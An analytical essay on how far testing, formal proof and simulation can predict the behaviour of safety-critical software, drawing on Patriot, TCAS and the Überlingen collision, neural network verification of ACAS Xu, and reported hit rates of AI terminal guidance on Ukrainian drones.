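Testing can't practically verify the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, as designers require of some aircraft controls. To see a single failure, testers would need to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Extrapolating from the improvement after each repair doesn't solve the problem. In one program they examined, removing the second and third faults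 cut the failure rate from 98 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but removing the next three only brought it to 0.08 per cent. A line fitted to that trend reaches the required rate after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Weapons rarely have to meet such a strict requirement, and launch decisions come up less often than adjustments to an aircraft's controls. A simulator that runs one track in a tenth of a second can run three million in three and a half days. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.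 One error per million tracks may be modest in that sense, but it would still be too many for a war like that of 2003, in which a good chance of no shootdown could require a rate as low as one in 48 million.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a related result in 1993 when they calculated the chance that a clean record will continue. If a tester begins with no opinion, treating every value of *p* as equally likely, then after *n* clean cases the chance that the next *m* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a million clean cases, the next million have only an even chance of being clean. For 99 per cent confidence in the next million, the tester needs 99 million clean cases first, or a good reason for confidence before the tests begin.

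Knowledge of the code can supply such a reason. Anyone who reads Phalanx's three tests can tell without trials that the gun ignores IFF. An engineer who knew that Patriot's clock error grew steadily could have found the 20-hour limit without a long test. Knowing the code also helps testers choose cases. Finding a fault that appears in 100 cases per million with 95 per cent probability takes about 30,000 random cases, but someone who suspects the cosine shortcut can find the fault in minutes by testing angles near 90 and 180 degrees. A learned model has no line of code that would raise this suspicion, although testers can still search for difficult inputs.

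### Representative of what?

The bound holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a software engineering blog post, changed the sample for the launch problem. Ron and colleagues had scattered their points evenly across a square. When the blogger made points near the middle more likely, the failure rate of three of the generated programs rose to 3.9 times its earlier value, while a fourth program failed less often. Changing only the random numbers altered the number of failures by 10 to 20 per cent. The trial was informal and covered only four programs, but the result is unsurprising because a different sample makes different faults matter.

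A test sample that omits a kind of case is worse than a skewed one. Suppose that one track in 100 in the field belongs to a kind that the testers never generated. After three million tests without a failure, the failure rate for the other 99 is below about one per million. The tests put no limit on the rate for the missing kind, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 per million, and more of the same tests will not lower it. At Dhahran the missing kind was any Scud that arrived after the Patriot battery had been running for twenty hours. For Sea Wolf it was probably two aircraft inside one radar beam, and for Patriot in 2003 it was a track created by another Patriot's radar.

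The trials must also be independent. A thousand radar looks at the same aircraft from the same battery are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A Patriot whose gate had drifted too far would have missed every Scud until someone restarted it, so its errors would have come in a cluster rather than at a low, steady rate.

The code does not contain the distribution of tracks, but a written rule still has one advantage over a fitted one because its reader can at least list the quantities that affect the result and ask the air command how often each will reach its limit.

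### Parnas and the battle nobody could rehearse

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from Soviet ballistic missiles. In a series of short essays published that year, he argued that nobody could justifiably trust the system's software before its first real use.

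- The designers cannot know in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys will look like to the sensors, so the rules that tell them apart rest on guesses.
- Some of the satellites and computers will fail or come under attack during the battle, and nobody can say which.
- Nobody can stage a realistic test, since that would require a full missile attack.
- The battle will be over too quickly for programmers to correct mistakes while it lasts.

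He added that a bridge that holds under two loads will normally hold under a load between them, but software is different. One changed digit in the input can send a program down a different path, so success at two test points does not guarantee success between them. In his experience, other large military programs became dependable because users found the faults and programmers removed them over years of service, but this program would not have years of service in which to do that.

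The defenders had serious replies. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme's managers, reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers first chose a suitable structure for the system. It proposed loosely coordinated battle stations that worked largely on their own, so that testers could infer how the whole system would behave from tests of its parts. Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, told Congress that he saw no reason why engineers could not build such software with the methods of the day. Others pointed to the American telephone network as an example of an enormous system that worked.

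The telephone network is a weak comparison because millions of callers tested it under representative conditions every day. The Eastport reply is better, but reasoning from the parts to the whole works only if the parts don't disturb each other. The Patriot radars may have disturbed each other in 2003, and the 1998 trials aboard Hue City and Vicksburg showed that Aegis and CEC did not work properly together, although each was a working system.

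Parnas's argument is also limited to a defence that must work the first time, against an attack in which a few missed warheads would be a catastrophe. A weapon can improve in service if people use it repeatedly and can tolerate some failures. Patriot improved against ballistic missiles between 1991 and 2003, but its errors with friendly aircraft persisted.

### What a proof excludes

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no tester thought of. The engineer writes a precise specification of what a program must do, then proves that the code meets it for every permitted input. If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out a whole class of failures, while a million clean test cases only put a bound on the failure rate.

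The best-known military example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2012 to make vehicles resist hacking. Its teams rebuilt software for several vehicles, including an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird, a light military helicopter. The design included seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that shares out memory and processor time). Its developers had proved, with a computer checking each step, that its several thousand lines of code match its specification. As a result, a program in one compartment cannot read or alter another compartment unless the configuration permits it. In 2015 a team of professional attackers received access to one part of the helicopter's computers and had six weeks to break into the rest, but failed to reach the flight controls.

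That outcome matched the proof's prediction, a rare case of predicting a system's behavior from its code. The prediction rests on assumptions about hardware, start-up and configuration that the proof does not check, and one team's failed attack is only modest evidence that other teams would fail. The theorem covers only the separation of compartments, not whether the autopilot flies well or whether a weapon on board would choose the right target.

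Patriot's clock shows how much depends on which statement the engineer tries to prove. An attempt to prove that the range gate stays within its tolerance for every running time up to 100 hours would have failed because of the program's mixed conversions, and the failure would have exposed them before the Scud came. If the statement had covered only running times up to eight hours, which was reasonable for a battery that moved often, the proof would have succeeded without preventing the deaths in the barracks.

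The Tornado case is harder because engineers could probably have proved that the software treated every track within the written limits as an anti-radiation missile, but the Royal Air Force board objected to the limits themselves. Engineers can sometimes do better by modelling how aircraft move and proving that a rule keeps them safe, as they have in collision avoidance, but that proof is only as reliable as the model.

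Even a carefully prepared specification can leave a choice of readings to whoever proves a program correct. Knight and Leveson had revised theirs after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they believed it caused none of the faults their programs shared. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found that it lets a programmer measure the angle at the middle point on either side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but under the rule for comparing numbers with limited precision, the inner angle can fall on one side of the limit and the outer angle on the other. Two programs that both follow the text can therefore disagree in borderline cases about whether a launch condition holds. A proof based on either reading would show that the program using that reading is correct.

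## Aircraft collision avoidance: written rules and a neural network compared

There is no public case of written rules and a learned model doing the same job in a weapon, but aircraft collision avoidance is a close parallel. Since the 1990s engineers have programmed it with hand-written rules, then with a computer-calculated table, and experimentally with neural networks that imitate such a table. Researchers have tried to prove properties of each. The task is similar to a weapon's because the software tracks nearby aircraft, decides within seconds which ones are dangerous, and can contribute to deaths if it gives a wrong order.

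### Rules, a table and a network

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) uses hand-written rules, and airliners with more than 30 seats have had to carry it in the United States since 1993. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and gets their distance and height from the replies. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the computer works out when each aircraft will be closest and compares the time remaining with written thresholds. With typically 25 to 30 seconds left, it orders the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

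The designers of its successor, ACAS X, wrote a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties instead of thresholds. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for an order to the pilot. If an order now leaves a collision risk of 0.2 per cent, its expected penalty is 100 + (0.002 × 10,000) = 120. If the system waits a second, the danger may pass with no penalty, or it may grow until the best remaining action has an expected penalty of 400. Waiting is better if the danger has less than a 30 per cent chance of growing (0.3 × 400 = 120). Nobody wrote that 30 per cent threshold, which follows from the penalties and the model. The computer stores the results in a table, and the aircraft's unit looks up the answer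 in flight.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also orders turns. Its early tables took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables' scores in less than three megabytes. The training examples came from a calculation, not from recorded flights.

### A readable specification, checked by machine

Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, described TCAS II's rules in a formal language that aviation experts could review without training in computer science or mathematics. The FAA adopted this description as the official specification, which was about 400 pages long according to *TCAS specification*, a University of Washington slide. Heimdahl and Leveson then used tools to check that the rules gave a response to every input and never gave two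 conflicting ones.

Anderson, Beame and colleagues, in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, checked a preliminary version from 1993 with a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property. Their model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ possible states, so the program handled them in groups rather than one at a time. They reported these results among others:

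- The system never ordered a descent below 1,000 feet above the ground, as its designers intended.
- It could order a faster descent below 1,450 feet, which the designers had meant to forbid. Someone had typed the wrong inequality sign.
- After a descent order changed to a climb order, the display could combine "climb" with a target rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute downwards.

The researchers had already noticed the typing error by reading the rules as they translated them for the model checker. The model checker found the contradictory display, which required a particular order of events over three steps. Both faults could be foreseen from the written rules, although Anderson and colleagues did not know whether the faults survived in later versions.

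The analysis did not cover the reversal flaw that later mattered most. Anderson and colleagues modelled about 30 per cent of the specification. They left out the part that tracks other aircraft and decides on climbs, descents and reversals, and let its outputs vary freely. At that time, TCAS could reverse a climb or descent order only when the other aircraft did not have TCAS. Reversals between two TCAS aircraft came with version 7, which the standards committee completed in 2000.

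Analysing the whole specification would not have been enough to find the flaw, because whether a reversal comes in time depends on how quickly aircraft change height and whether pilots obey. An analyst would have had to model both and state the property that the aircraft must miss each other. Testing the software against the specification, as Abdul-Baki, Baldwin and Rudel (1999) describe, would also have missed the flaw, because the software did what the specification required.

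### When one pilot disobeys

Version 7 allowed reversals between TCAS aircraft mainly for cases where one pilot ignores an order or does the opposite. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and 25 seconds before they meet, aircraft A's unit orders a climb and aircraft B's unit orders a descent, both at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet per second). In the standard model, a pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches the ordered rate 3.1 seconds later, after moving 39 feet, and moves another 422 feet in the remaining 16.9 seconds. Each aircraft whose pilot obeys therefore moves 461 feet.

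| Pilot A, ordered to climb | Pilot B, ordered to descend | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| climbs | descends | 922 feet |
| stays level | descends | 461 feet |
| descends in the same way as B | descends | none |

In the last row, aircraft B is safe only if its unit reverses its order and tells the pilot to climb. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar) and *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) describe the written rules that prevented this reversal.

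- A unit kept its order as long as the order would still work if its own pilot followed it. While pilot A descended, his unit could keep calculating that a climb would solve the problem.
- Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. The other unit could only change its order to match.
- A reversal required more than a minimal vertical distance between the aircraft, and two aircraft descending together do not have it.

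Each rule has a reasonable purpose. The priority rule, for example, stops both units from reversing at once. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) attributes the reversal logic to assumptions and engineering judgment that experience in service later called into question.

### A correct warning and a collision

Analysts working for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found the flaw in early 2000, just as European airlines were starting to install version 7. In their simulations, reported in *EMOTION-7 Final Report* (Arino, 2003), near collisions were 2.2 times as frequent with TCAS as without it when one pilot disobeyed and the system issued a reversal. With the reversal rules switched off, they were 4.2 times as frequent, so the rules helped, but they acted too late or too seldom. Those were the worst cases, and across all the simulated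 European encounters in which one pilot disobeyed, TCAS still removed about four-fifths of the risk.

In October 2000 the team proposed a correction. On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of his collision avoidance unit's command to climb. An abrupt manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The team then found similar events over Belgium, France and Germany. In the Belgian case the reversal of the command came one second before the closest approach, instead of the ten seconds the proposed correction would have given.

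On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 were at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev's crew followed a late instruction from the controller to descend, although their TCAS unit ordered a climb, while the Boeing's crew obeyed their unit's order to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's unit ordered its descending crew to climb faster. Neither unit reversed its order, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

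Chabert concludes that TCAS met its specification but that the reversal rules did not achieve their purpose, and that either the original correction or a later, extended one could have helped. Zeitlin and colleagues judge that a reversal might have prevented both the Japanese near miss and the collision. FlightGlobal reports that the German investigators pointed out that the system allowed only one response to an order, which was to follow it. That was a sound rule for pilots. Arino calculates that if both crews in the Belgian case had obeyed, the aircraft would have been separated by more than 1,000 feet without a reversal.

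But the assumption that pilots obey was wrong, as radar recordings around Boston showed. Most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high percentage moved the wrong way. The programmers could not have learned this from their code, just as Patriot's engineers could not have learned from their code how long crews left a battery running.

### From proposal to correction

| Date | Step |
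|---|---|
| Early 2000 | EUROCONTROL's analysts find the flaw in simulation |
| October 2000 | They propose a correction |
| July 2002 | The Überlingen collision |
| September 2002 | They find a related flaw in encounters with aircraft without working TCAS |
| 2004 | They complete a draft of the extended correction |
| June and September 2008 | American and European standards bodies approve version 7.1 |
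| March 2012 | European rules require it on newly certified aircraft |
| December 2015 | European deadline for aircraft already in service |
| January 2017 | International deadline for existing units |

Standards bodies approved the correction almost eight years after the first proposal, and airlines then had several years to install it. The approval dates come from *TCAS II version 7.1*, a page on an aviation safety site. The later dates come from ATM Master Plan's *Implement ACAS II compliant with TCAS II change 7.1* (2022) and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012).

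Part of the delay came from the European team's work, from 2000 to 2002, to convince the FAA that the encounters were realistic. After a meeting in June 2001, the FAA's technical centre repeated the analysis and confirmed it. The delay also improved the correction, since the first proposal left the priority rule in place and so would have helped in only half of the cases.

The estimate of the danger was based on only two such events, which one European airline had in 14 months while flying about 30,000 hours a month. That gives 4.7 events per million flight hours, or about 59 a year across Europe's 12.5 million annual hours. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that such an event has a 0.46 per cent chance of ending in a collision, which implies roughly one collision every four years. With so few events, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about one collision a year to one in thirty years.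 Even one in thirty years was worth acting on, and a collision had already happened.

Correcting the rules proved difficult even for people who understood them in detail. Reviewers read the proposed change line by line and found a few significant logical errors. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, reports on about 8.4 million simulated encounters, which the FAA timed to be as hard as possible for the system. When one pilot ignored the system's order, the new version prevented 648 near collisions that occurred with the old one and caused 40 that did not. When both pilots obeyed, it prevented none and caused 23, mostly involving very fast climbs or descents and an uncommon combination of equipment.

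An early draft of the correction had done worse when both pilots followed the system's instructions. The analysts traced this to a part that dealt with a problem seen only in simulation, and the designers withdrew that part. Chludzinski writes that a fix for one kind of encounter often makes another kind unexpectedly worse. The same thing happened with successive versions of Patriot's software.

This is one of the best cases of practical foresight in rule-based software. More than two years before the collision, the forecast described the geometry of the encounter and the pilot's mistake, and included a remedy. Most of the forecasting was done by simulation, which works equally well with a table or a neural network. As with Patriot's clock, the readable rules were more useful afterwards, because engineers could see why the order did not reverse, then change only the conditions responsible.

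### Checking the ACAS X table against a theorem

A table has no chain of conditions to follow, so analysts of ACAS X used a different method. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) first proved at which positions and speeds an order is safe, without reference to the table. A near collision here means that two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same time.

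The earlier example shows how such a condition arises. Suppose the other aircraft flies level at the same height and only one pilot manoeuvres. He takes five seconds to react and 3.1 seconds to gain his first 39 feet, then climbs at 25 feet per second. He reaches 100 feet 2.4 seconds later, about 10.6 seconds after the order. A climb order is safe if it leaves him more time than that and unsafe if it leaves less. The theorem covers every combination of height, speed and distance that meets its assumptions. It also covers later orders that can change the first one.

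Jeannin and colleagues then compared the theorem with the advice given by a real version of ACAS X and found cases where they conflicted. In those cases, under the assumptions, the proof does not guarantee that the table's advice is safe, and the developers have an exact position and speed to examine. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), by another team, applied probabilistic verification to questions chosen with the ACAS X developers, to go beyond what simulation could cover.

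The guarantee depends on what the other aircraft does. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres, which limits what they guarantee in real encounters. If a proof assumes that the other aircraft flies steadily, it does not cover a pilot who starts to descend after the order. A later proof can allow more manoeuvres, but when the aircraft are already close, there may be no order that is safe against all of them.

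### Proving properties of a network

A neural network calculates its output in layers. In the ACAS Xu networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we fix which units pass on their sums and which pass on zero, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and a solver can check that formula for every input to which it applies.

A network with one input *x* and two units illustrates the method. Its output is max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.

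- If *x* is 0 or less, both units give zero and the output is 0.
- If *x* is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is above 1, both are active and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The second unit cannot be active alone, so these cases cover every number. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this exponential growth is the main obstacle to proof.

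In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the number of cases to check by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the solver could not finish otherwise. They applied it to 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs (such as the distance to the intruder and its heading) and 300 units in six layers. Earlier methods could handle networks only about a tenth as large.

They checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on one. The properties they proved included that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was close and directly ahead, for the networks and ranges they checked. Other properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five possible outputs when the intruder was distant and much slower, and the solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks checked for it. The solver ran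 out of time on a few questions.

These results weaken the idea that nobody can reason about a learned model before using it. The networks had no readable rules, but when analysts stated a requirement, the solver either proved it for a whole range of inputs or found an input that violated it. Anderson and colleagues had obtained the same kinds of answer about TCAS from its written rules.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, count about 50 safety properties that researchers had verified on the ACAS Xu networks. These properties concern single outputs, and the paper lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the remaining difficulties. Other researchers later analysed the complete loop, in which each order changes the position from which the network gives the next one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft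 that followed every order at once and an intruder that flew straight, but still found encounters in which a prototype network led to a collision. As with TCAS at Überlingen, meeting the properties that analysts checked did not establish that two aircraft would miss each other.

### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark for verification tools, but in 2017 they were close to the limit of what those tools could handle. By 2022 the annual verification competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although the tools had to rule out only the effects of small changes to particular pictures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran every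 tool on hardware of equal cost. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are often used to process images.

The number of units is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. A proof for every position an intruder could occupy covers far more inputs than a proof for slight pixel changes to one photograph, so a successful proof about a large image classifier does not establish how it behaves in general. It is also much harder to state "no tank in this picture" mathematically than "intruder within 3,000 feet and straight ahead".

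### How much of this applies to weapons

Among weapons, the closest match to ACAS Xu is one that classifies tracks. Patriot's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles used a few measured quantities, such as speed and dive angle, and a small network doing the same job would be no larger a verification problem than ACAS Xu. Engineers could try to prove that the network never labels a track slower than 250 metres per second as a missile. They could also search for the fastest and steepest friendly approach that it would misclassify. With inputs this simple, it is realistic to demand proof for both written and learned classifiers.

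Tracks are less dependable in war than in civil aviation. TCAS gets an aircraft's height from that aircraft's transponder, but an enemy missile sends no such signal and a friendly jet's transponder may have failed. Enemies may also try to deceive a weapon by jamming it or imitating a harmless aircraft, which intruders don't do to TCAS. If interference between radars created the false missile track over Iraq in 2003, a proof about the classifier would not have prevented the F/A-18 from being shot down.

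Weapons also provide much less experience to learn from. European airliners flew about 12.5 million hours a year, and analysts could replay radar recordings of real encounters through corrected software and compare the results. An air-defence battery may go for years without a real engagement, and most of the friendly aircraft it tracks never come close to meeting its rules for firing.

Designers could also measure the networks' error at any point by comparing them with the ACAS Xu table. They could calculate that table because geometry defines a near collision. But a battery's decision whether a fast, descending object with no IFF reply is a missile or a Tornado with a dead transponder can't be settled by geometry. To calculate a table for that decision, designers would need to know how often each appears over that particular battery and how much harm each mistake would do.

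## Learned target recognition against the written-rule record

An ACAS Xu network takes five measurements as input, so engineers can state in those terms which answers would be dangerous. A drone's camera produces several hundred thousand numbers for each picture, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a tank. Target recognition from images therefore uses learned models, and this is where written and learned logic should differ most in predictability. But written rules failed at Dhahran, over Kuwait and above Überlingen, so the standard for comparison is lower than a rule that always does what its readers expect.

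### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones

Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control just before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance software takes over for this last stretch. Kateryna Bondar describes several versions in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for a Washington think tank. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, an attack goes as follows:

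- The pilot flies to the area and finds a vehicle on the video.
- The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around the vehicle.
- One algorithm follows the vehicle from picture to picture while another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the vehicle's outline.
- The drone flies into the vehicle, whether or not the radio link holds.

The module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. The pilot can therefore lock on before the drone reaches the jamming.

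A simpler tracker, with no learning, stores the patch of pixels that the pilot marked and searches each new picture for the closest match, so a shadow or a branch across the vehicle can make it lose the target. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) credits The Fourth Law's module with following targets through shadows and tree cover. Both kinds are in use, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report of a Business Insider interview, which says terminal guidance may be pre-programmed or may use a more advanced AI system. A hit rate for "AI drones" may therefore include some drones guided by written rules.

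In these systems a person chooses the target, but others find targets themselves. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on open-source data to detect infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. The software locks on from a kilometre away and can fly a drone up to three kilometres without a pilot's help. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes, citing the defence ministry, long-range drones that search live video for military equipment in the final phase of flight.

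Breaking Defense reported in *The revolution that wasn't* that, according to experts, neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet got AI tracking to work well enough for war. According to Trench Art, short-range drones began receiving AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

### Who measured the hit rates

The best-known figures come from Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, who put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones puts the rate for the Hornet, a mid-range drone, above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

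The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports the most controlled result. Seven companies flew the same scenario in what the ministry calls its first large-scale test of automatic guidance with clear criteria. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

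| Published by | Who measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Officers and makers, in interviews | 70 to 80% of attacks succeed, up from 10 to 20% |
| DroneXL | One brigade, preliminary data | 80% hit, up from 20% |
| RBC-Ukraine | Trials of one company's module | All of the first 10 launches hit |
| Modern Ghana | A Russian Telegram channel | Above 80% |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | The ministry and its innovation cluster | Six of seven companies hit at least twice in three attempts |

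The figures agree more closely than their quality warrants. Makers want to sell drones and units want more of them, so both have reason to report high success rates. CSIS also reports that a target used to take eight or nine drones and now takes one or two. This is probably the same estimate in another form, since a rise in the success rate from about 12 per cent to about 75 per cent would produce it.

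The size of the improvement depends on how skilled the operators already were. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 per cent. For a crew that already hit 40 per cent of its targets, reaching 75 per cent would be less than a twofold improvement.

The success rate also depends on which missions people count. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how technical faults and weather limited the drones during his six months on an attack-drone team. A unit might plan 100 missions, cancel 30 because of weather or faults, lose 20 drones on the way, lock on with the other 50 and hit with 40. Its success rate would be 80 per cent of locks, 57 per cent of launches or 40 per cent of planned missions. Terminal guidance can improve only the share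 of locks that become hits.

Small trials leave a wide range of possible hit rates. Ten hits in ten launches are good evidence of a hit rate above 74 per cent, since a lower rate would produce that result less than one time in twenty. In the ministry's test, a drone with a true hit rate *p* passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits one time in five therefore has a 10 per cent chance of passing, one that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance, and one that hits three times in four has an 84 per cent chance. If all seven companies had the same hit rate, six passes would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 45 to 96 per cent. The test can screen out poor modules, but it is too small to separate good ones from excellent ones.

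Euromaidan Press reported that a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that handles moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Industry figures quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said the software often needs improvement and its performance depends on conditions at the front.

A hit rate also doesn't show what happened to the 20 to 30 per cent of drones that didn't hit their targets, which matters most for predicting harm. They may have crashed in a field, failed to explode or followed the wrong vehicle. The ministry's account of its test mentions one target vehicle and no other traffic, so the test could hardly have shown a lock jumping from one vehicle to another.

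### A specification to check against

The rule that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile had written limits, so the Royal Air Force board could compare them with the threat from Iraq and say that they were too broad. A learned recogniser is trained on pictures in which people have marked the objects, and it has no written limits to compare. The closest thing it has to a specification is the list of labels those people used.

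A list of target classes can be loose. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested public detectors on military footage. To make civilian training data usable, they merged battle tanks, armoured carriers, cars and vans into one class, "vehicle". One civilian collection contributed bicycles, boats and hot-air balloons to that class, while another left out two-wheelers. The merged class was a reasonable choice for measuring whether a detector finds things at all, but a detector could score perfectly without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

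Engineers can write a specification for the whole weapon, as the Ukrainian ministry did when it set a distance, a kind of target and a number of hits. Testers can check the weapon against it from outside, whatever the software contains. They cannot check a part of learned software against a statement of what that part should do, except in small networks with a few measured inputs, like those used in collision avoidance.

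Engineers can check written rules against a specification, but this protected fewer people than one might expect, since two aircraft collided above Überlingen even though their collision avoidance software met its specification.

### How errors arise

A written rule typically goes wrong when an unforeseen object meets its conditions, as the towing aircraft did for Yugiri's gun, whereas a learned model can go wrong because of a condition that nobody stated. In an invented example, a small model gives each picture a score of 0.4 × (how tank-like the outline is) + 0.6 × (whether there are track marks) and reports a tank if the score exceeds 0.5. It learned these weights because nearly all the tanks in its training pictures stood in muddy fields.

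| Picture | Outline | Track marks | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in a muddy field | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | tank |
| Car on a road | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | no tank |
| Tank on a road | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | no tank |
| Tractor in a muddy field | 0.3 | 1 | 0.72 | tank |

If the test pictures come from the same fields as the training pictures and contain no tractors, the model makes no mistakes. It has only two weights, so it is easy to see that it relies mostly on mud. A real detector has millions of unlabelled weights, which makes this kind of reliance much harder to spot.

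Heat is a realistic source of such patterns. An infrared camera records warmth, and a vehicle's warmth depends on its engine, its materials and the weather of the past few hours. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* that an ordinary colour picture does not reveal these factors. A model trained mostly on vehicles that had just been driven might learn to identify vehicles by their warm engines and miss one that had stood overnight.

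Terminal guidance also changes what happens when a person can no longer intervene. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course, but one that has locked on continues its attack, even if the pilot sees an ambulance sign after the link has dropped. In Patriot's automatic mode, the attack likewise went ahead if the operator hesitated. Both effects are easy to foresee without knowing anything about the recognition software.

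### When the place, the height or the camera changes

Detection studies usually report average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence to the box. Testers lower the required confidence step by step, and at each step they calculate what share of the real objects the detector has found and what share of its boxes are correct. A score of 100 means the detector found every object, with well-placed boxes and no false alarms. The score can't be converted into a hit rate.

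Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained an infrared vehicle detector on three collections of drone images and tested it on two others not used in training, Kust4K and VTUAV. Kust4K has a viewpoint similar to that of the training images, most of which came from drones flying at 80 to 120 metres. The VTUAV images came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, where vehicles look much larger.

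| Training images | Score on Kust4K | Score on VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Real infrared images from the three other collections | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| The same, plus artificial infrared images of the new setting | 60.1 | 38.4 |

The same detector scored half as much on VTUAV as on Kust4K. The datasets differ in scenes and cameras as well as height, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gap. One large collection also supplied 95 per cent of the images in the three training sets, so the detector may be more specialised than the use of three sets suggests.

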